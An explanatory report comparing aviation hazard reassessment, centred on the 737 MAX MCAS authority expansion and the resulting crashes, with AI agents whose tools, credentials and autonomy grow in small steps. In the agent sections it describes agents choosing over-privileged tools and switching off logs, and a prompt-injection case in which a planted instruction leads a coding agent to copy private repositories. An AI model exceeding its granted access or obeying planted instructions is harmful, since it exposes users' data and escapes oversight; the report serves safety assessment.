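# Reassessing hazards when an AI agent's permissions and authority expand step by step

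## What a hazard assessment covers and how a change can outdate it

A safety assessment is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers write it for a specific design, the conditions it will work in, and the people who will be ready to step in. If any of these changes, the argument may no longer hold, and someone has to decide whether to reassess the system.

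Aviation has dealt with that decision for decades, but it is newer for AI agents, programs in which an AI model acts on computer systems as well as answering questions. An agent can gain tools, access and freedom from human review in small steps while its model stays the same. Aircraft makers have a written method for judging hazards and a well-documented case of an assessment that became outdated. Boeing expanded the authority of MCAS, a flight control function on the 737 MAX, after it had classified the function's hazard.

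### How aviation assesses a hazard

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives makers of large airliners guidance on how to judge what a failure could do. It replaced a 1988 version, which Boeing followed for the 737 MAX.

Engineers begin by listing what each function of the aircraft does and how it could go wrong. The list can be short even when the software is complicated. For example, a system that predicts windshear, a sudden shift in the wind, can raise a false alert, give misleading information or stop predicting. The engineers then judge how each failure would affect the aircraft, the crew and other people, and assign it a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much analysis the manufacturer has to do.

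| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | Analysis the FAA expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | A review of the design and installation |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, much more work, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | Comparison with similar proven systems, or a qualitative analysis; more for some complex systems |
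| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | A detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | The same, and a showing that no single failure can cause it |

A fifth class, failures with no effect on safety, has no limit. Each figure is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the failure over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

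The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. Officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all such accidents together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each. Although the figure rests on rough estimates, the FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. The FAA also warns that meeting the figure does not by itself prove a design safe.

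A mistaken class has large consequences because a major failure is allowed to happen ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, notes that the class also drives the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. An error at this early stage therefore affects everything based on it.

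### The assumptions inside a severity class

The effect of a failure depends both on which part fails and on how far the system can act. The FAA includes built-in limits on a failure's effects among the standard techniques of safe design. A motor that can move a control surface only slightly does less harm when it runs out of control than one that can drive the surface to the end of its travel. If engineers later widen that limit, the failure's original severity class may be wrong.

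The same failure can be worse in bad weather, in a particular phase of flight or far from an airport, and the FAA expects engineers to account for the worse circumstances when they choose a class.

People are the hardest part of the analysis because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. Engineers may assume that the crew is certain to carry out the remedy for a failure if the crew can recognise the failure and the remedy does not overload them or demand exceptional skill or strength.

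The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control input and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- The crew follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing relied on such assumptions when it classified unintended activation of MCAS as major. A severity class therefore applies to a failure under a particular limit on the system's reach, a particular set of conditions and a particular human response. If any of these three changes, the class can become outdated even if the part that fails stays the same.

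### What an AI agent is and how its authority grows

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply. Software around the model reads some of its output as commands and carries them out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes agents as language models that are given tools, credentials and an objective, and then choose their own actions. Tools are functions the model can call, for example to search files or send email. Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity. Most deployments also have approval rules, which specify the actions a person must approve first.

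Authority is how far a system can act on the world without a person's consent to each act. Autonomy is how long and how freely an agent works before a person checks or approves. Both can grow a great deal while the model stays the same:

- The agent gets a tool that can write. Where it could only read a database, it can now alter or delete records.
- Someone gives it a broader credential, for example a token for all of a company's code where the old one covered a single project.
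- It gains persistent memory, so that a mistake or a planted instruction from one task can affect later ones.
- A person approves fewer of its actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone.
- It runs for longer. More actions pile up before anyone looks, and some may happen after the reasons for approving them have lapsed.
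- It hands work to sub-agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with leave to buy one item that delegates to two others, each with leave to buy one. Both keep to their limit and together they buy two.

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) call this kind of change "authority drift", and they built software to detect it. They also count switching off logs as authority drift. This doesn't let an agent do anything new, but it removes the record anyone could later use to work out what the agent did.

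Some changes don't show up in the agent's settings. For example, a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Zhou and Zhang argue that the system must then check whether the original grant still covers the tool.

### Permission and effective access

A permission is an explicit grant that lets an agent use a tool, a credential, data or a system. Effective access is what the agent can actually reach, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. Parkinson and colleagues define this more precisely as "effective authority", the set of all operations the agent can cause the deployment to perform at a given moment, each paired with the resource it acts on. The set includes operations the agent can cause directly and those it can cause through any credential or tool server within its reach.

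Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep projects in separate stores called repositories. A user asks it to summarize the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. But if the user has logged the assistant in with an older, broad type of token, it has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, and they work on any repository open to that user. According to a report that Parkinson and colleagues cite, an attacker's instruction in a public repository could cause such an agent to copy out its user's private repositories.

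A gap can also open when a system converts a user's permission into a credential. In a hypothetical case from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one named person. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail without those limits. The mail service verifies the credential and delivers whatever the agent sends, to any recipient, even though each component works as designed.

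Excess permission is common in ordinary software too. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. Conventional programs mostly don't use the excess, because their programmers fixed the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. In another study they cite, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough. An assessment that lists only the actions people meant to allow will therefore miss others that the agent can take and sometimes does.

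### Small steps from an old baseline

The baseline is the configuration someone last assessed in full. Suppose a company assesses a coding assistant that reads issues in one repository and drafts summaries for a person to check. A month later, the team lets it write code because a build is failing. The team gives it a token for all repositories because the next job is in a different one. The team also stops reviewing small fixes, lets the assistant run overnight and connects it to the web so it can look up documentation.

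Few teams would call a safety review for any one of these steps, but the cumulative change makes the last full assessment out of date. The assistant can now alter every product the company makes while the staff are asleep, and it reads text written by strangers as it works.

Risk does not necessarily rise evenly as an agent gains permissions. Parkinson and colleagues describe a dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside world. An attacker needs all three to plant an instruction and have the data sent out, so adding the third makes the attack possible, and it may look like the most harmless of the three. The FAA similarly warns that aircraft failures which are minor or major by themselves can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

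Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want developers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow and to retest whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a new authorization decision whenever a tool's declared effects change. Neither proposal requires a full assessment after every change, which teams that adjust their agents daily could not carry out. How much a team reassesses therefore depends on who decides what a change affects.

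The FAA requires a manufacturer that modifies an aircraft to assess, at minimum, how the modification affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be a new programme of analysis or a simple statement that the old assessment still applies. Small changes can each be approved with such a statement. If every reviewer compares the new version only with last week's, each comparison can be correct even though nobody has examined the total change. A trigger, a condition set in advance that obliges someone to reassess, can prevent this if it is based on the total change from the baseline as well as the size of the latest step.

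Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the system as it now stands, and would let an agent keep its authority only on evidence that is both. Tests of the assistant that read issues are still valid, but they don't apply to the assistant once its permissions have expanded. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent itself hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a trading agent is assessed for calm markets, and the assumptions behind its authority fail when a severe disruption hits.

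### Where the aircraft comparison is weak

Flight-critical software must do the same thing every time in the same circumstances, but AI agents can vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, none released later than mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of tests, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores over tasks. A task on which an agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models. Two years of releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability, although the newest models broke rules less often. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than of how a flight computer will.

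Agents also lack agreed failure probabilities. Pan and colleagues note that the field has no common definition of a failure and seldom records exposure, the amount of use during which failures could have happened. Companies testing self-driving cars in California report the miles they drive, so analysts can calculate how often the cars drop out of autonomous mode per mile. They can't calculate a similar rate from a list of agent incidents with no count of tasks or tool calls, which rules out per-hour targets for now. Severity classes could still work, since even in aviation the FAA treats the classification of failures as a qualitative judgement.

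Aviation's calculation would be hard to apply to AI agents in any case, because it assumes that failures are independent. In one FAA example, a hidden fault that is present a thousandth of the time combines with a second fault that occurs once in a million hours, and 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ gives the required 10⁻⁹. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a developer who uses one agent to check another cannot simply multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

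Finally, the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that engineers must consider in this analysis. But people may plant instructions in the email or web pages that an agent reads. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it the same day, so past frequency is a poor guide to how often this kind of failure will occur.

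## MCAS: a flight control function that gained authority after its hazard was classified

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the A320 that Airbus was bringing out. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. The previous model's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground because of the aircraft's 1967 design. Boeing therefore mounted the new ones higher and further forward, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff.

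The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. FAA rules do not allow the control column to become lighter to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, but on the MAX it did. Boeing tried small vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would not need simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator.

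Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer. It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots also tilt the stabilizer, which they call trimming, with a switch on the control wheel so that they don't have to hold the column against a constant force. The column moves the elevator, a hinged panel on the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer tilts far enough nose-down, a pilot pulling on the column can no longer raise the nose.

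### The first version and its hazard class

Boeing first designed MCAS for the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the aircraft makes a tightening turn at high speed. Airline pilots would not normally fly it. MCAS acted only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and only if it detected both a high angle of attack and a high G-force. It could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6°, out of 4.2° of possible nose-down movement. The G-force condition helped prevent false activations, according to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

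Even this version removed an older protection. On Boeing jets since the 707, a switch had stopped the stabilizer from trimming nose-down when the pilot pulled back on the column. MCAS had to override that switch, because a pilot in a wind-up turn is pulling back when MCAS needs to act. As a result, pulling back, a pilot's natural reaction to a dropping nose, no longer stopped the stabilizer. Peter Lemme, an engineer who writes the blog Satcom Guru, argues that the override alone should have put a false activation in the hazardous class.

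Boeing tested false MCAS activations in a full-motion simulator in late 2012. Engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have, either to the 0.6° limit or for three seconds. Pilots then recovered the aircraft from level flight and a wind-up turn. Boeing classified the failure as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles an airliner ordinarily uses. It classified the failure as hazardous in the operational envelope, which extends from there to the point where the stall warning sounds.

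Boeing applied the hazardous limit of one failure in 10 million flight hours only to MCAS malfunctions that occurred outside the airplane's normal envelope. FAA guidance on flight testing puts the probability that an airliner is outside that envelope at one in a thousand, so MCAS could malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The major class already required a stricter rate of 10⁻⁵, so meeting it appeared to satisfy the hazardous limit too.

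Lemme objects that a malfunction that begins when the aircraft is already outside the normal envelope is always hazardous, and that the design should have had to meet the full requirement. An international panel that reviewed the certification took a similar view of the one-in-a-thousand figure, in a passage Lemme quotes. The panel believed that the FAA had meant the figure for choosing flight tests and that other manufacturers did not normally use it as Boeing had.

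Because the hazard was classified as major, Boeing also did not have to produce a fault tree, a diagram that traces which failures, alone or together, could cause an event. KNKT notes that the industry generally requires one only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. The investigators believe that the omitted analyses could have identified a single part whose failure had serious effects.

In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome catastrophic, because the aircraft had gained speed the pilot could not bring back under control. From July 2015, Boeing recorded this in an internal document, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, since no specific rule required it to. One slow response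 is poor evidence of how often airline pilots would be slow, but it showed that a few extra seconds could raise the failure two classes, from major to catastrophic.

### The expansion of March 2016

Flight tests later showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the leaders of the MAX programme approved a version of MCAS that would act in those conditions too. The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement there to 2.5°, about four times the original. The limit at high speed stayed almost the same, at 0.65°.

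Boeing also dropped the G-force condition. A slow approach to a stall in level flight does not produce the load of a tight turn, so the condition would have kept MCAS from activating where Boeing now needed it. This left the angle of attack as the measurement that triggered MCAS. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one at a time and switched sides between flights, so a single faulty sensor could now activate it.

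These sensors are vanes in the airstream, where birds and airport equipment can damage them. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016 an adviser asked what a faulty reading would do, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The committee's staff found that the chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, did not know at the time that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

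Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and had less power to push the nose down. A pilot could also stop it by pulling back on the column.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review panel, describes MCAS as changing from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. In the cover letter, the panel's chair asks whether poor communication helped hide the risk of taking software designed for high-speed turns and modifying it for low-speed flight.

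Boeing reviewed the hazard after the change and kept the same classes. Accounts of the review differ. The NTSB records that pilots evaluated the new version in the motion simulator, but KNKT found that the simulated activations reached only the high-speed limit of 0.6°, not 2.5°. Boeing's explanation, which Satcom Guru quotes, is unclear because it refers both to a simulator evaluation that rated the low-speed failure as minor and to a decision by engineers that this failure did not need a piloted simulation. Lemme interprets the minor rating as applying to a movement of 0.6°.

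The engineers concluded that the tests from 2012 were still valid because they considered a false activation more severe at high speed than at low speed, and the high-speed limit had hardly changed. Boeing's written safety assessment for the stabilizer still listed the maximum as 0.6°, although Boeing had told some FAA staff about the new figure. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

### What the new limit meant in seconds

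MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27° per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise a false activation and three more to respond. In those four seconds the stabilizer would move 4 × 0.27 = 1.08°, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The full 2.5° movement takes 2.5 ÷ 0.27 = 9.3 seconds. This is consistent with flight recorder data from the two accidents, in which the first activations lasted about ten and nine seconds.

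The original version of MCAS probably moved the stabilizer at the same speed as the later one. Satcom Guru quotes two Boeing documents that point to this. A certification plan first submitted in March 2014 describes a signal that let MCAS run the stabilizer motor at its higher speed with the flaps up, and a 2016 analysis describes three seconds of stabilizer movement as "the same magnitude" as before. Neither passage gives the original rate as a number. If it was 0.27° per second, the first version would have reached its 0.6° limit in 2.2 seconds. AVweb, however, describes the change as one from 0.6° in ten seconds to 2.5° in ten seconds, which would mean that the rate quadrupled along with the limit.

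The table shows how far one false activation would move the stabilizer at that rate, depending on when the pilot stopped it.

| Time until the pilot stops it | Original limit (0.6°) | Low-speed limit from 2016 (2.5°) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.6° | 0.81° |
| 4 seconds, as Boeing assumed | 0.6° | 1.08° |
| 8 seconds | 0.6° | 2.16° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

With the original limit, the software stopped the stabilizer before Boeing expected the pilot to react, so the amount of movement didn't depend on how quickly the pilot responded. After the change, the movement stayed near 1° only if the pilot reacted in time. Boeing's analysts noticed that three seconds of movement would not reach the new low-speed limit, and they mentioned this when explaining why they needed no new simulation. It should have worried them, because it meant that they were now relying on the pilot instead of the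 software to restrict the movement.

Boeing made a similar choice when it showed that pilots could control the aircraft with the stabilizer out of position. The rule requires a test after three seconds of stabilizer movement at the normal rate. Boeing used the rate of the pilots' trim switch, 0.2° per second, so the test started from 0.6°. At the MCAS rate, it would have started from 0.81°.

### Why Boeing treated many activations as one

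MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switch. It started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, as the FAA (2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The limit on stabilizer movement therefore applied to each activation and not to the total movement.

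Two full MCAS activations without correction add up to 5°, more than the 4.2° available. If the pilot briefly touched the trim switch between them, the stabilizer could reach its nose-down stop in a little over 20 seconds. At 0.6° per activation, reaching the stop would have taken seven activations.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations during development. They judged these no worse than a single activation because they assumed that the pilot would trim the aircraft fully after each one. Every activation would then start from the same trim position, so the movements would not accumulate.

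The reasoning holds only if the pilot fully reverses each movement. If a pilot reverses 80% of each 2.5° movement, every activation leaves the stabilizer another 0.5° out of position. After eight activations it is 4° out, even though the pilot has responded every time. A partial correction could even be worse than none, because using the switch for any length of time reset MCAS and allowed it to activate again. A pilot who held the column and left the switch alone would have faced only one activation.

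The problem had appeared in a test flight on 13 June 2016, more than two years before the first crash, when a Boeing pilot found MCAS working against him as he tried to trim the aircraft at low speed. An engineer asked whether this was a safety or certification issue. In a reply quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a colleague thought it was not a safety issue, but gave one exception that accurately described the danger: a pilot who struggled against MCAS might eventually end up "in a large mistrim".

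Investigators tried the combination in a simulator after that crash. Countering one activation took considerable force on the column. After two activations with no trimming in between, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

### What the simulator tests left out

According to the NTSB's September 2019 report, Boeing engineers produced the false activations in the simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating a fault that could have caused the movement. Pilots therefore had only one problem to deal with, and its signs were clear. They saw the trim wheel beside them turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop.

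A faulty angle-of-attack sensor produces many signs besides stabilizer movement. The aircraft's computers also use its reading to calculate airspeed and altitude, so the captain's readings differ from the first officer's, and alerts appear for both airspeed and altitude. The stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, may run continuously. Neither Boeing's tests nor the stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these effects. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests had focused on how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement, whatever its cause.

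The simulator tests therefore left out the distractions when checking Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect the pilots' response. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other manufacturers to account for every alert that could accompany such a failure.

FAA guidance was also weak, because it did not clearly tell manufacturers how to account for multiple alerts when they assumed pilots would respond correctly. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had warned that no method existed to estimate the probability of human error in a particular design, and that methods for validating assumed responses needed improvement. The NTSB thought better methods had probably appeared since then, but certification did not require them.

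### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a 737 MAX with one that read about 21° too high. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the stick shaker ran continuously and the displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS began to push the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. This crew, the first to encounter the fault, landed safely.

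According to KNKT, this crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out what to do. The captain then used two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards he reported the speed and altitude problems but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, as Boeing had expected. But on the MAX, pulling back no longer stopped the stabilizer, and MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the trim switch. The second time, he used the switch after eight seconds, twice the time Boeing had assumed. The crew lowered the flaps again for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not activate. Once they raised the flaps,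 it activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose back up. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the stabilizer moved further nose-down with each cycle. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds the rules allow for a brief two-handed effort. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

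The pilots could have stopped MCAS with the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and stopped when the pilots trimmed. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, so they had no description to compare with what they saw.

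On 7 November the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a faulty sensor, with an instruction to use the runaway stabilizer procedure. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5° shortly after takeoff, 59° above the right one. The stick shaker started, the left and right speed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement. When MCAS activated again, he reversed all of the second movement, but the rest of the first remained.

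The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but left the nose heavy, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. With the electric motor disconnected, they could move the stabilizer only with a hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabilizer moves further out of position. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

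The NTSB found that the pilots had responded differently on the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed. The safe landing at Jakarta shows that a crew could recover from the fault, but it is weak support for classifying the hazard as major, because that crew needed almost four minutes and Boeing had allowed only seconds.

MCAS was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. Investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and the Florida company that supplied the faulty sensor, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). But faulty sensors and incomplete reports are ordinary problems in aviation, and Boeing knew that these sensors failed. Its 737s had recorded 25 stick shaker activations in 17 years, mostly due to sensor faults, and none had led to a loss like this.

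### Why the larger authority did not lead to a new assessment

In April 2019, an FAA spokesman told the New York Times that the change had not led to a further assessment because it did not affect "the most critical phase of flight", which the FAA considered to be cruise at higher speeds. He added that aircraft often need larger control movements at low speed. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* quotes both remarks.

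This is a reasonable way to treat many changes, because a severity class already allows for the worse conditions and should stay the same if a change affects only milder ones. A given tilt of the stabilizer also has more effect at high speed, so if MCAS had only been able to move the stabilizer by the same 0.6° in slow flight, the old tests would probably have covered it.

But the limit at low speed was now four times as large, and nobody could tell from the old tests whether 2.5° in slow flight was milder than 0.6° in fast flight. The change had also removed the G-force condition, so the failure of one part could now activate MCAS falsely in ordinary flight. Comparing phases of flight could not reveal this risk, because the comparison did not address what could trigger MCAS.

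The comparison also assumed that the low-speed setting would operate in the conditions Boeing had designed it for. Lemme points out on Satcom Guru that Boeing did nothing to reduce the movement when the aircraft was not actually at a high angle of attack. On the Ethiopian flight, the aircraft was flying fast when a false reading caused MCAS to apply a correction meant for a slow aircraft close to a stall.

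Boeing says in its defence that it did reassess MCAS, reviewing the hazard classes whenever the requirements changed and using its standard assumptions about pilots. In 2019 it told investigators that pilots could return to level flight with the control column or the trim switch, and that they would treat continued stabilizer movement as a runaway stabilizer. Boeing has also said it told the FAA many times about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff observed the new version in flight tests.

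Much of this is accurate. The NTSB agrees that the assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In an unfinished review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in Boeing's information but no violation of the rules. However, Boeing's reassessment assumed that pilots would respond to the new authority as they had been expected to respond to the old, and it reused simulator results from the old limit, so it could hardly have produced a different hazard class. Boeing also had its own record of a pilot who had needed more than ten seconds to respond, a delay that mattered far more once MCAS could keep moving the stabilizer for nine seconds.

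Boeing also had reasons to want MCAS treated as a small change. Minutes of a 2013 company meeting warn of a "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, and staff planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it new, and the committee's staff acknowledged that it had done so in some documents. The minutes do not prove that Boeing altered a hazard class to save money, but they show that its staff knew closer scrutiny could lead to more certification work and training.

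A more severe hazard class would have changed the design. KNKT argues that a hazardous failure should not have depended on one sensor, since a designer normally needs two to meet the limit of one failure in 10 million hours. But one sensor comes close to that limit, since the 25 stick shaker activations occurred over more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. KNKT calculated a rate ten times higher from the short history of the MAX, but based it on only one sensor failure. Even if one sensor had met the hazardous limit, a fault tree would have shown that its failure could activate MCAS. A catastrophic class would have ruled out the design, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

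The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and in November 2020 published its conditions for returning it to service. Boeing says the new version of MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, and a pilot can always override it with the column. It activates once for each high reading, and the stabilizer stops while the elevator still has enough movement to control the aircraft. The FAA also required that a safe landing after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

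## What reviews of delegated certification found after the 737 MAX crashes

Under delegated certification, Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, several official reviews examined how MCAS had gained authority without a new assessment by the FAA. They disagreed about how much delegation was to blame, but found many of the same gaps in how Boeing and the FAA had handled a change partway through the project.

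### How the FAA delegated work to Boeing

Federal law allows the FAA to authorise qualified people and companies to examine designs, test them and issue certificates in its name. Boeing has held its current form of authorisation since 2009 and does the work through an internal unit. Boeing pays the unit's members and selects them under FAA guidelines, but they represent the FAA when they approve a document or a test. The FAA audits the unit, which had 1,399 members in early 2020, 1,004 of them in engineering, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process.

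The FAA keeps some decisions, such as those on exemptions and special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design feature that existing rules do not cover. For the rest, it decides project by project which to retain and which to delegate. The MAX project had 93 certification plans, each covering how Boeing would show that one part of the aircraft met the rules. The FAA first retained 58 and delegated 35, then delegated more as the work went on, which is normal in a large project. An FAA order explains that the agency's direct involvement is more useful when a company's representatives lack experience and less so once it trusts them to make a finding.

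### The rule for changed products

In January 2012 Boeing applied to amend the 737's 1967 certificate instead of applying for a new one. Amending an existing certificate is common. By 2020 the FAA had amended the 737's certificate for 13 later models, and the certificate for the Airbus A320 family had 43 amendments.

Amendments fall under section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, known as the Changed Product Rule. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) summarises the rule as requiring the change and the areas it affects to meet the latest requirements on the date of application. Everything else keeps its earlier approval. A manufacturer may use an older version of a requirement if the change is not significant or does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the latest version would be impractical or add little to safety. The MAX therefore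 had to meet a mixture of requirements, some from 1967 and some newer than Boeing's application.

The rule lets engineers concentrate on what is new instead of proving again that parts with decades of service are safe. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what a change affects. Boeing listed 12 significant changes when it applied, including new engines, a longer nose gear strut and a reshaped tail cone. MCAS was not listed separately but came under the eleventh change, "system revisions".

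### Who reviewed the certification, and how

The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine the MAX's flight controls. Elaine Chao, then Secretary of Transportation, appointed the Special Committee. She also asked her department's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, for a factual history, which it published as a timeline (DOT OIG, 2020). The office followed with an audit in February 2021. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months.

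| Review | What it examined | Evidence and method |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Whether the flight controls met the standards, and how to improve the process | An independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities; four weeks of meetings; two weeks reading documents held by Boeing |
| Special Committee, January 2020 | How the FAA certifies aircraft, with the MAX as an example | Five aviation experts; six months of briefings and interviews with the FAA, Boeing, Airbus, unions and trade associations |
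| DOT OIG, June 2020 | Events from Boeing's application to the second crash | A detailed timeline, without recommendations |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, September 2020 | The design, development and certification of the MAX | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews, five hearings, and whistleblowers |
| DOT OIG, February 2021 | FAA certification guidance and its oversight of Boeing's unit | An audit with 14 recommendations, all accepted by the FAA |

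The Special Committee called its approach collaborative, not investigatory, and it made no technical evaluation of the aircraft. It therefore depended heavily on what FAA and Boeing staff told it. The House investigators had far more internal records, but they worked for the House committee's Democratic majority. The Inspector General's evidence may also have gaps. After a separate twenty-month investigation, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed that office's review.

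### What "areas affected by the change" left out

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. It judged that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately cover cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how people work with the equipment.

The angle-of-attack sensors show how this happened. Boeing carried them over from the previous 737, and MCAS did not alter them. Because they were neither a change nor an area affected by one, the rule did not require reassessing them, even though a false reading from one of them could now activate MCAS. The panel recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", which would include these sensors.

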